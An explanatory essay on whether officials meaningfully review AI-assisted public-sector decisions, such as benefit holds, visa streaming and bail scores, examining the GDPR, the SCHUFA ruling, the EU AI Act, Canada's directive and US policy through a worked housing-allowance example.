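# Human final decisions in public-sector AI: what the human-centric principle requires and where oversight fails

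## What the principle says and how an administrative decision is made

When governments describe AI in public administration as human-centric, they mean that it should help people and that a person should keep authority over decisions that affect someone's rights or interests. This commitment, the human-centric principle, mostly concerns administrative decisions, which are a public body's decisions about a particular person or firm, such as granting a benefit, refusing a visa or setting a tax bill. Agencies that follow the principle usually have a computer system produce a score, summary or recommendation, and have an official make the decision. The official may be a caseworker, a screener who takes calls about children, a visa officer or, in bail hearings, a judge.

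### A benefit claim from form to appeal

A cleaner loses a third of her hours and applies for a housing allowance, which her city pays to tenants who earn less than €1,100 a month. The case and its figures are invented, but the order of events is common.

At intake she fills in an online form and uploads a payslip. Software sends the form back if a field is empty, files the payslip as an image and sorts the claim into a queue. No official has looked at the claim yet. If the form has no field for irregular hours, nobody at the agency will learn that she works them unless she mentions them elsewhere.

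Data matching comes next. She declared her regular pay of €940 for June, but the tax authority's payroll register shows €1,180 because her employer paid out unused holiday that month. The system flags the mismatch. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by staff at the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, discusses a similar case. It argues that when income records conflict with declared income, a welfare system should alert an official and, where necessary, hand over the case. By contrast, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which between 2016 and 2019 matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, often issued debt notices for discrepancies without adequate human oversight.

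A statistical model then gives the cleaner's file a score, say 0.71, which is the estimated probability that the agency would be overpaying her. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes the same step in employment services, where a model uses features such as a jobseeker's age, gender and care duties to predict, for instance, the chance of finding work within three months.

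Someone at the agency sets the rule that turns a score into a recommendation. For example, if claims scoring above 0.6 must wait for further evidence, the caseworker's screen shows the recommendation "hold payment" for a claim that scores 0.7. With a threshold of 0.75, the same claim would have gone through.

Tschiatschek and colleagues describe the decision process in symbols. The algorithm receives only a person's recorded features X, computes a prediction P from them and derives a recommended treatment T̃. The official sees P and T̃, may also know some of H (everything about the person that X leaves out), and chooses the final treatment T. The model received the cleaner's monthly total but not the payslip, so the "holiday pay" line belongs to H, and a caseworker who opens the image of the payslip can see it. Knowing some of H can help or harm the decision, because an official may use facts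 that nobody gave the system but may also react, without noticing, to a claimant's race or gender.

The agency then writes to her. Software can fill in a template, and a language model can draft the whole letter. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that administrative law in most democracies requires agencies to give reasons for consequential decisions and communicate them to the people affected. If the caseworker held the payment because of the 0.71, the true reason is statistical, and the caseworker may be unable to put it into words. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* lists the difficulty of giving reasons for decisions that come from opaque models as an open problem, along with human review before a case reaches court and the effectiveness of the court's review.

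Those last two matter if the cleaner appeals. A second official reviews the file, and a judge may do so later. Software can also sort appeals, summarise the file or draft the reply at this stage. A reviewer who opens the file sees the same 0.71.

So a system can act at all seven stages, and the promise of a human decision applies most directly to one of them. The type of system can also vary. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish five types: hand-coded rules, learned models that a person can read ("glass-box"), learned models that a person cannot read ("black-box"), general-purpose models such as chatbots, and agents that carry out a series of steps. In the cleaner's case, hand-coded rules might check the claim for mismatches, a black-box model might score it, and a general-purpose model might write the letter.

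### What governments have promised

The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that governs AI systems on the European market, sets out the human-centric principle in its first article. One of the Act's purposes is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 1* page. The same sentence commits the EU to a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and to supporting innovation. Amendments in the text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpone the detailed duties for high-risk systems but do not change that sentence.

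Article 1 does not define "human-centric". *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*, a passage in the preamble published on ai-act-law.eu, adds that AI should "serve as a tool for people" and that its ultimate aim should be human well-being. *Recital 61* is more definite about courts, stating that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". That sentence covers judges, not benefit offices, but commentators often read a similar rule into the general phrase "human-centric". The web guide *Human Agency and Oversight*, for example, describes the human-centric approach as protecting rights and dignity by keeping a "human-in-the-loop".

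The most widely shared statement of the principle is in the OECD's *AI principles*, which the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions now endorse them, including the EU. The principles call for AI that augments human capabilities, for "human agency and oversight", for mechanisms to override or switch off a system that risks undue harm, and for enough information to let people challenge an output that hurts them. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, the 2019 version said "human determination" instead of "human agency and oversight". The newer wording fits a wider range of arrangements, because determining an outcome means deciding it, while a person can oversee a process and decide nothing until something goes wrong.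 The change may, however, have been only a matter of drafting.

Estonia includes the principle in its national strategy. One objective of *Estonia's Digital Agenda 2030* (2025) is an "AI-powered government". According to Paes (2023), in the Tallinn University of Technology master's thesis *From Ethics to Action*, the agenda also calls for a human-centric approach, under which AI should generate public value, safeguard fundamental rights and uphold democracy and the rule of law. The government's AI plan for 2022–2023 repeats the commitment to human-centred and trustworthy AI, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Estonia’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Kratt Strategy) for 2022–2023*. Paes reports that Estonian public bodies had introduced more than 120 AI solutions by the end of 2023. Some supported decisions, but none made automated decisions. An Estonian statement in *The Annual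 AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives a later figure of about 200.

A shortage of workers also motivates the Estonian plans. Paes traces the first strategy to demographic pressure and a wish to move staff from routine tasks to more valuable ones. IES (2026), a research institute in Lublin, reports the same reasoning behind the newer Eesti.ai programme and puts the budget of the current Kratt plan at €85 million. Agencies must assess whether a planned system will save costs, improve services or speed up decisions, according to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025). These aims do not contradict the human-centric commitment, but careful review takes officials' time, which the systems are meant to save.

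### Three claims inside one phrase

People who invoke the principle tend to treat three claims as one. The performance claim is that an official and an AI working together decide better than either does alone. The authority claim is that a person makes the final decision. The correction claim is that this person can catch the system's errors.

A person can formally make the final decision without catching any errors, as when a caseworker signs every recommendation unread. Results can also improve without a person making every decision. If an agency lets software grant the simple claims and sends the doubtful ones to staff, the combination may well do better than either staff or software alone. Officials can also catch many errors and still make the results worse. If a system gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and officials correct 40 of those but wrongly change 60 that were right, the number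 of errors rises from 100 to 120.

The claims also need different evidence. An agency can make the authority claim true, at least on paper, by issuing a rule. Testing the performance claim requires comparing error rates, and testing the correction claim requires counting the wrong outputs that officials notice and correct. The OECD's phrase about augmenting human capabilities is weaker than the performance claim, since an official may do better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone.

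The EDPS's list of flawed assumptions includes a counterpart to each claim: that humans and machines work better together, that operators have the authority to decide, and that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. Its main examples are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the British exam-grading algorithm of 2020 and an IBM system for recommending cancer treatment. Single cases like these show that each assumption can fail, but not how often it fails in a benefits office.

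### Terms for what the person does

The cleaner's claim can also serve to fix the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | In the cleaner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A system gives a score, ranking, summary, draft or recommendation to an official who decides | The screen shows "hold payment" and the caseworker chooses |
| Solely automated decision | A decision takes effect without a person having real influence on it | The hold takes effect once the score passes 0.6 |
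| Human in the loop | A person approves each decision | Nothing happens until the caseworker signs |
| Human on the loop | A person monitors the system and steps in on exceptions | Claims run through by themselves while a supervisor watches for odd ones |
| Human over the loop | A person sets the system's purpose and limits without handling cases | A director picks the model and the 0.6 threshold |
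| Override | The official's decision departs from the system's output | The caseworker pays in spite of "hold payment" |
| Nominal review | A person signs but lacks the time, information, competence or authority to change the result | The caseworker has a minute per file and cannot open the payslip |
| Meaningful review | A person can assess the case, can change the result and does so when there is reason to | The caseworker reads the payslip, spots the holiday pay and releases the money |

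In the symbols above, an override is any case in which T differs from T̃. "Over the loop" is the least settled of these terms. As defined in the table, it is close to the role of what Tschiatschek and colleagues call the strategic decision-maker, the politician or regulator who chooses the system and its goals. They call the person who handles the individual case the practical decision-maker.

The line between decision support and a solely automated decision is harder to draw than the table suggests, and legal duties can depend on it. An official who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias) adds nothing to the decision, and the EDPS regards the process as equivalent to an automated one. It cites the term "quasi-automation" for such human decisions. Where officials rely heavily on recommendations, it wants agencies to treat the system as if it were operating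 on its own. The organisation chart does not show whether officials exercise their own judgment or defer to the system.

The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. That definition assumes part of what an agency would want to find out. The definition in the table covers what the reviewer can do and does, and leaves open whether the decisions get better on the whole.

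### Discretion

How much judgment an official exercises depends on the kind of decision. When the state pays a pension from the age of 67, for example, the official only has to compare the applicant's date of birth with today's date. If two officials disagree about the result, one of them has made a mistake that a third person can demonstrate. If the register has the wrong date of birth, the remedy is to correct the register.

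A neighbour calls a child-protection office to report shouting at night and a bruise on a four-year-old's arm. The screener must decide whether the risk to the child justifies a visit. She weighs the bruise against the explanation for it, the father's drinking against the grandmother who lives downstairs, and the harm of missing abuse against the harm of investigating a family that has done nothing wrong. Two competent screeners may disagree, and later events may never show who was right, because nobody sees what would have happened after the other choice. This room for choice within the law is called discretion. The EDPS notes that where a task has no clear right answer, the person overseeing the system needs criteria for what counts as a good decision. Unlike an override in the pension case, which either fixes an error or makes one, an override here may be only a second opinion, so without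 such criteria the correction claim has no clear basis.

Many decisions mix the two. Checking the cleaner's income against the limit is arithmetic, but deciding whether the man who stays with her four nights a week is a partner whose earnings count takes judgment. A rule that leaves no discretion can still be a bad one. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a system that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. Even when an official applies this rule correctly, it may discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave.

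Officials who use discretion in dealing directly with the public, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, are usually called street-level bureaucrats, a name from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). They have more cases than time, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these habits together are the policy citizens actually meet, whatever the legislature intended. Software changes who exercises this discretion. Rystrøm and colleagues, following the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describe a shift from street-level to system-level bureaucracy, in which programmers write into code the choices that officials used to make case by case.

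Keeping officials in the loop gives them back some power but reduces the control of whoever chose the system. Tschiatschek and colleagues observe that if officials may depart from recommendations as they like, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the results. A minister who wants more women in training courses, for example, depends on hundreds of caseworkers in different regions who may not know that this is the goal. They also prove that capping the share of cases that officials may override does not remove the problem, because a minister who ignores how officials will use their overrides can still pick the wrong algorithm for her goals.

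Governments and scholars give four main reasons for having an official decide. The official may catch an error, such as a bias or a misclassification, before it harms anyone. The official can also fit the decision to the person by considering circumstances that the form has no field for. The third reason is responsibility, because someone must be answerable for public action. The last is legitimacy, because people may accept the state's power over them only if another person exercises it, listens to them and gives reasons they can dispute.

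## What the rules require of the person who decides

A rule on government AI can require that a person take part in the decision, that this person be free to depart from the system's output, or that the review be thorough. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found all three approaches among 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. (Green elsewhere gives 19 for the largest group, but only 20 fits the total.)

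The proportions mean little because they depend on which documents Green included. Green searched for recent laws and official guidance, then added manuals, policies and court cases about two controversial sets of American risk tools, one for criminal justice and one for child protection. All ten documents about these tools stress discretion, but only four of the others do. The categories are more useful than the counts because each approach leaves a different gap between what the text requires and what the human-centric principle promises.

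### Limits on solely automated decisions

The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

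The Article 22 exception that matters most for a benefits office is legal authorisation. A claimant normally has no contract with the office, and she can hardly refuse consent freely when it pays part of her rent. But a national parliament can pass a statute that lets software alone decide her claim. The statute must at least give her the right to have a person intervene, to give her point of view and to challenge the decision. Under Article 22, then, an official need not decide the claim, but a legislature must first approve full automation and the claimant must be able to reach a person afterwards.

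Other countries have copied the model with variations. According to Green, Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default, while Bahrain, Brazil, Québec and Uganda permit them but require protections for the people affected.

Green's main objection is to the word "solely". In bail and child protection, where government algorithms have caused some of the loudest protests, a person usually makes the final decision already, so a restriction on solely automated decisions has no effect. Elsewhere an agency can avoid the restriction, at least by the letter of the law, by adding an employee who signs whatever the system produces. Such laws may even encourage agencies to do this.

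European regulators have tried to close this gap through interpretation. Green quotes 2018 guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, which requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The gap is therefore narrower in Europe than the wording of Article 22 suggests, but it remains a problem in practice. The GDPR requires an agency to be able to demonstrate its compliance, but a claimant who suspects a rubber stamp rarely knows how long the caseworker had her file open.

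### When a score is already the decision

The most important judgment on where an automated decision begins is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she took the case to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the EU Court.

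Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. On the effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that when a lender draws strongly on a score, producing that score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 then prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies, and the prohibition holds even if the person concerned never invokes it.

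The Court's other reason was that a narrower reading would leave people without an explanation. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide information about the logic behind the score. The lender might have that duty, but it generally lacks the information.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, stresses that the score counts as a decision because of the finding about refusals. The legal status of a score therefore depends on how people use it. The same score can be an automated decision at a bank that always follows it, but only information at a bank that weighs it against a client's history.

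The cleaner's housing claim from the previous section shows how the ruling might apply to welfare. Suppose the city buys its risk scores from a data company, 1,000 claims a year exceed the 0.6 threshold for a hold, and caseworkers hold payment on 980 of them. This is close to SCHUFA, because an outside firm calculates the score and the office nearly always follows it. A month without the allowance would probably count as a significant effect for someone who earns €940. The scoring would then need one of the Article 22 exceptions, even though a caseworker signed every hold.

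If caseworkers instead opened the files and released 400 of the 1,000 claims, the score would hardly play the "determining role" that the Court described. The judgment sets no percentage that separates these cases, so if caseworkers held 850 claims, a court would have to look at how they worked.

The analogy is weaker if the city calculates the score itself. The same public body then runs the model and makes the final decision, so the Court's concern about missing explanations applies much less. A judge could ask whether the caseworker had any real influence on the hold. If she had none, the hold is a solely automated decision, and the judge does not need to treat the score as a separate one.

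Any such test also depends on which cases a court counts. Suppose the city has another 9,000 claims below the threshold, and caseworkers pay all of them as the system recommends. Of the 1,000 flagged claims, they hold 500 and release 500. The caseworkers then agree with the system in 95 percent of all cases but reject half of the recommendations that would hurt a claimant. Under SCHUFA, the flagged cases are the right ones to count, because that judgment's finding concerned what happened to people with low scores.

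A high rate of agreement with a system does not show whether officials are using their own judgment. Caseworkers who held 980 of 1,000 flagged claims may have deferred to the system, or they may have checked every payslip and found the system right. Green notes that European and British guidance nevertheless treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is effectively solely automated. Green objects that if an agency needs many overrides before it trusts a system, it should improve the system or stop using it. A low override rate is better treated as a reason to inspect the process than as proof that officials have stopped using their own judgment.

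### Britain's new articles and the EU's proposal

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, such as the cleaner's score. The British regulator had already said in its 2020 guidance on the old Article 22, quoted by Green, that a decision does not fall outside the article "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it", a view that now has a basis in statute.

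But the Act also permits more automation. For most significant automated decisions, a British agency now needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, not one of the listed exceptions. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use specially protected data, such as health records. An agency could therefore automate a hold on a housing payment, which depends on income, more easily than a decision on a disability claim that depends on medical evidence. In both cases Article 22C requires the agency to inform the claimant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful involvement. The British text is clearer than the EU text about what the human must contribute, but it requires human involvement in fewer cases.

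The EU may change its own version, Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission's *règlement omnibus numérique* (2025), a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, would turn the article from a right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also let a company rely on contractual necessity even where a person could have made the decision. Both changes matter more to banks and insurers than to a benefits office, which would still need legal authorisation. The French government submitted the proposal to its parliament for scrutiny in January 2026. The existing Article 22 applies until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a new text.

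### Freedom to disagree, and Canada's impact levels

Policies that stress discretion address cases that bans on "solely" automated decisions miss. They allow a system to advise an official, provided the official may reject the advice. Green's American examples are mostly assurances by the people who build or run the tools. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a model to help screen calls about child abuse and neglect, says its supervisors have full discretion over each call. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS tool, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, encouraged staff to override the computed risk where appropriate.

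In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court made this kind of assurance a legal condition. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as the scores informed the sentence without determining it, and it required a written list of concerns about the tool to accompany each score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this reasoning is contradictory, because judges have no reason to use a score that cannot change a sentence, and the scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

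The objection is strong against a general rule but weaker against the ruling on Loomis himself. A tool can leave one defendant's sentence unchanged and still alter others. The court did not provide a way to tell, when a score did matter, whether it had informed the sentence or determined it. A judge can meet the condition by saying she exercised discretion, and an appeal court has little to check her statement against.

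The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, sorts systems into four impact levels and requires more human involvement at the higher ones. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are brief and reversible. Level II decisions have moderate impact that is likely to be reversible and short-term. Level III decisions have high impact that can be difficult to reverse, and Level IV decisions have very high impact that is often irreversible. The April 2023 version lets a system decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, a department must build specific points for human intervention into the process, and a human must make the final decision.

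Other duties increase with the level. In the 2023 text, departments don't have to train staff at Level I and only have to provide documentation at Level II. Staff must complete training courses at Level III. At Level IV, the courses must be recurring and the department must be able to verify that staff completed them. A Level III system needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration.

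The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers partial automation, including cases in which an officer makes the final decision. A department that uses a score to advise caseworkers still has to assess the system and meet the requirements for its level. The directive thus avoids the main weakness of Article 22, under which most of the protection depends on whether a decision was "solely" automated.

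Whether a human must make the decision depends on the impact level. Departments work out the level with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A two-week hold on the cleaner's allowance looks reversible and short-term, which suggests Level II and no compulsory human decision. If the hold makes her miss the rent and lose the flat, the effect is much harder to undo, and Level III seems to fit better. The senior official responsible for the programme is also responsible for completing the assessment, so the person who judges the risk may have an interest in a low score. However, the directive requires departments to publish the results, and outsiders can dispute them.

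The Canadian rule sets no standard for the quality of the final decision. A caseworker who approves a Level III recommendation after 30 seconds has made the final decision, and the 2023 text does not specify what she must examine first. The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would require that people at Levels III and IV review the system's recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. Departments would also have to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use the records to find and correct problems.

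An amended directive followed on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes in general terms, as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. A log of overrides would improve on a right to override alone, because the department could see where officials and the system disagree. It would still have to check those cases to learn which was right.

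### Meaningful review and the AI Act

The seven documents in Green's smallest group recognise that a person can take part in a decision without contributing to it. None of them defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green draws three components from them. The reviewer needs the competence and authority to disagree, an understanding of how the system works, and enough independence from it to weigh all the relevant information. Green considers the last very hard to achieve and doubts that the other two improve decisions, and therefore prefers to make agencies justify a system publicly before they adopt it.

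Green's group includes the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In the adopted Act, the duties are mainly in two articles and apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A supplier can argue that its product is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the product profiles people, as the cleaner's score does.

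Article 14 requires the provider, the company or agency that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or both. Paragraph 4 lists what the person assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

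She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. In the housing office, she might need to know that the payroll register mixes holiday pay with regular wages. She must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A caseworker who reads the cleaner's 0.71 as evidence of fraud has misunderstood it.

Another clause requires the provider to enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since people can know about a bias and still have it, and a warning on the screen might satisfy the text. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

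Paragraph 4 also requires that she be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. The power to disregard an output matters most in casework, because a caseworker who thinks one score is wrong needs only to release one payment, while stopping the scoring system affects every claimant in the queue.

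Article 26 covers the deployer, the body that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is using the system.

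These articles come closer than the other rules to describing a capable reviewer, but they do not set a maximum caseload or a minimum time per file. A claimant's lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but that is open to interpretation. Neither article requires a person to make each decision. An agency could have a trained supervisor monitor the system, rather than have an official decide each case, and still comply with Article 14. Article 22 of the GDPR and national law determine whether the agency may automate the individual decisions.

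The strictest form of oversight in the AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, for instance when a camera system compares the faces of passers-by with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Public bodies have most use for such systems in these fields, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

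The 2026 amendments to the Act give public bodies more time to prepare. Under the earlier timetable, given in an EU text that the French Sénat published, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Older systems may have longer still, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave providers and deployers of high-risk systems already intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply.

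### Federal agencies in the United States

A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, governs American federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The "principal basis" test resembles the SCHUFA test, since both depend on how much the decision relies on the output.

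For such systems, an agency must test before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, and train and assess the staff who operate the system. It must provide human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", and a fail-safe where practicable. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies one year to put these practices in place and required them to stop using high-impact AI that did not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

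The memorandum does not require a person to make every high-impact decision. It calls for "suitable" oversight, so each agency must work out how much is enough. The 2024 memorandum it replaced had also directed agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of certain AI systems in favour of a human alternative. The current memorandum does not govern the tools in Green's survey, because state courts and county child-protection offices are not federal agencies.

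### The duties side by side

As proof, these rules mainly require assessments, logs and training records. None of the rules sets a minimum share of wrong outputs that the reviewer must catch, so an agency can comply with any of them without testing the claim that reviewers correct errors. The table's Canadian row follows the April 2023 text.

| Rule | Who must act | When | With what power | What proof |
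|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The agency, or the firm whose score largely decides the case | Before automating, and again when a claimant seeks human intervention | To reconsider an automated decision | A valid exception, safeguards and evidence of compliance |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The agency and the person it assigns to intervene | Usually after the decision, when the claimant requests it | To reconsider a contested decision | Information for the claimant; no fixed test of "meaningful" involvement |
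| Canada's directive | A human decision-maker at Levels III and IV | Before the decision is final | To make the final decision | Published impact assessment and peer review; verified training at Level IV |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider | Before the system goes on the market or into service | To design in the means to disregard, reverse or stop the system | Technical documentation and instructions for use |
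| AI Act, Article 26 | The agency and the overseers it assigns | During use, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses | To use the means of intervention that the provider supplied | Logs for at least six months; competent and trained overseers |
| AI Act, two-person verification | Two trained people, unless an exception applies | Before anyone acts on a remote biometric match | To confirm or reject the match | Two separate verifications |
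| US memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency and its trained operators | Before and during high-impact use | To oversee and intervene as suits the use | Pre-deployment tests, impact assessment and monitoring |

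## What the system settles before the official sees the case

Most of these duties apply when an official has a case in front of her. By then, the office's software may have determined whether she sees the case, how suspicious it looks, which facts appear on her screen and what reasons the draft letter gives. Suppose the cleaner's housing office receives 10,000 claims a year and uses software for all four steps.

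| Step | Input | Output | What the caseworker can no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting cases | The form and register data for all 10,000 claims | A list of 1,000 claims for review | The other 9,000 claims and any errors in them |
| Scoring or ranking | The recorded features of one claim | A score such as 0.71, or a place in the queue | Which features raised the score, and what the model never received |
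| Choosing facts | The form, the payslip, letters and earlier notes | A case screen or a summary | What is missing, and often that anything is missing |
| Drafting reasons | The recommendation and the chosen facts | A letter or ruling ready to sign | The case for the opposite outcome |

A score narrows the decision partly by fixing the question. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) observes that authority often begins before any final decision, when need becomes a predicted cost, merit a score and risk a probability. Scores like the cleaner's 0.71 concern only overpayment, so a caseworker who works down the queue from the highest score will spend the year looking for people who get too much. Tenants who get too little may stay at the bottom of the queue, although no caseworker decided that underpayment matters less.

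A missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one. If the case screen shows that a cleaner declared €940 for June but the register lists €1,180, the caseworker can see the discrepancy and ask about it. If the screen shows only "income above limit", the caseworker has no reason to open the payslip, even though she could.

Drafting matters because writing reasons also tests them. A caseworker who has to explain in her own words why the payment must wait may find that she can't do it without looking at the payslip. If the letter already contains a fluent sentence about "a discrepancy between declared and registered income", she can sign without discovering this. The sentence is true, but it leaves out that holiday pay would explain the discrepancy.

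### Errors that nobody reviews

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 claims are wrongly assessed. The system sends 1,000 claims to caseworkers, and these contain 120 of the errors. The caseworkers correct 60 of them and introduce no new ones. That leaves 140 errors, 60 in claims that a caseworker reviewed and decided and 80 in claims that nobody opened.

The office corrects 30% of errors, because 60% reach a caseworker and caseworkers catch half of those. Better review can raise only the share that caseworkers catch. If they caught every error that reached them, they would correct 120, and the other 80 would still stand.

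Selecting cases is still useful because it makes caseworkers' time six times as productive. They correct 60 errors in the 1,000 selected claims, whereas a random 1,000 would contain about 20 errors, of which caseworkers with the same skill would correct about ten. But selection also makes the office's records misleading, because they include those 60 corrections and no information about errors in the other 9,000 claims. Even an office that checks a random sample of the unselected claims will learn slowly, since 500 of them would contain only four or five errors.

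The 80 missed errors are also unlikely to be random. If the developers built the model to find overpayments, underpayments will probably be overrepresented among the errors it misses. Underpaid tenants may never complain, because they received a payment and a letter.

Selection also burdens the people it picks out. In the example, 880 of the 1,000 reviewed claims were correct, and those claimants may have waited for their money. Real systems can have similar proportions. Fortune (2024) reports on a Danish welfare model, "Model Abroad", which uses nationality to look for people who have moved away without telling the authorities. According to the human rights organisation Amnesty International, 90 percent of the cases opened because of the model were not fraudulent. Finding one fraud in ten cases could still be far better than a random check would achieve, so that figure alone doesn't show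 that the model is useless. But a higher hit rate would not answer the objection to using nationality.

### When the first stage decides

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examine how Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits solely automated decisions, applies to "multi-stage profiling", in which automated and human steps follow one another. They argue that an automated early stage can rule out an outcome even though a person decides at the end.

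The effect is clearest when the system selects people for something they want. Say an employment office has 50 places on a training course and 500 applicants. Software ranks them and shows a counsellor the top 100. She reads all 100 files with care and chooses freely among them. The other 400 applicants are refused without anyone considering their applications, so a person has decided only 100 of the 500 cases.

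Binns and Veale point out that a process can have adequate human input in general and still leave a subset of people with none. In the housing office, that subset is the 9,000 claimants whose files no caseworker opened.

They also find it unclear where "the decision" is in such a chain. The SCHUFA judgment later partly answered this by treating a score as a decision when others draw strongly on it. It is also unclear whether an effect has to occur before it counts as significant. The housing model could have led to a hold for any of the 10,000 claimants, but did so only for some. Counting only actual effects would leave the other claimants unprotected from a process that could have hurt them, while counting potential effects might bring a large share of all sorting software under Article 22.

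The remaining difficulty Binns and Veale raise in their article is that attention to the final step distracts from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, thinks this may be the most important of their five points, because earlier automated steps shape the choices left for the person at the end. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can draw clear, fair and consistent rules from Article 22 for many realistic cases.

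The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has relied on the distinction between sorting and deciding. From 2015 to 2020 it used a "visa streaming" tool that put applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers gave applicants rated riskier more scrutiny. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, recounts how a migrants' rights group and the law firm Foxglove challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It dropped the tool before a court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on that defence.

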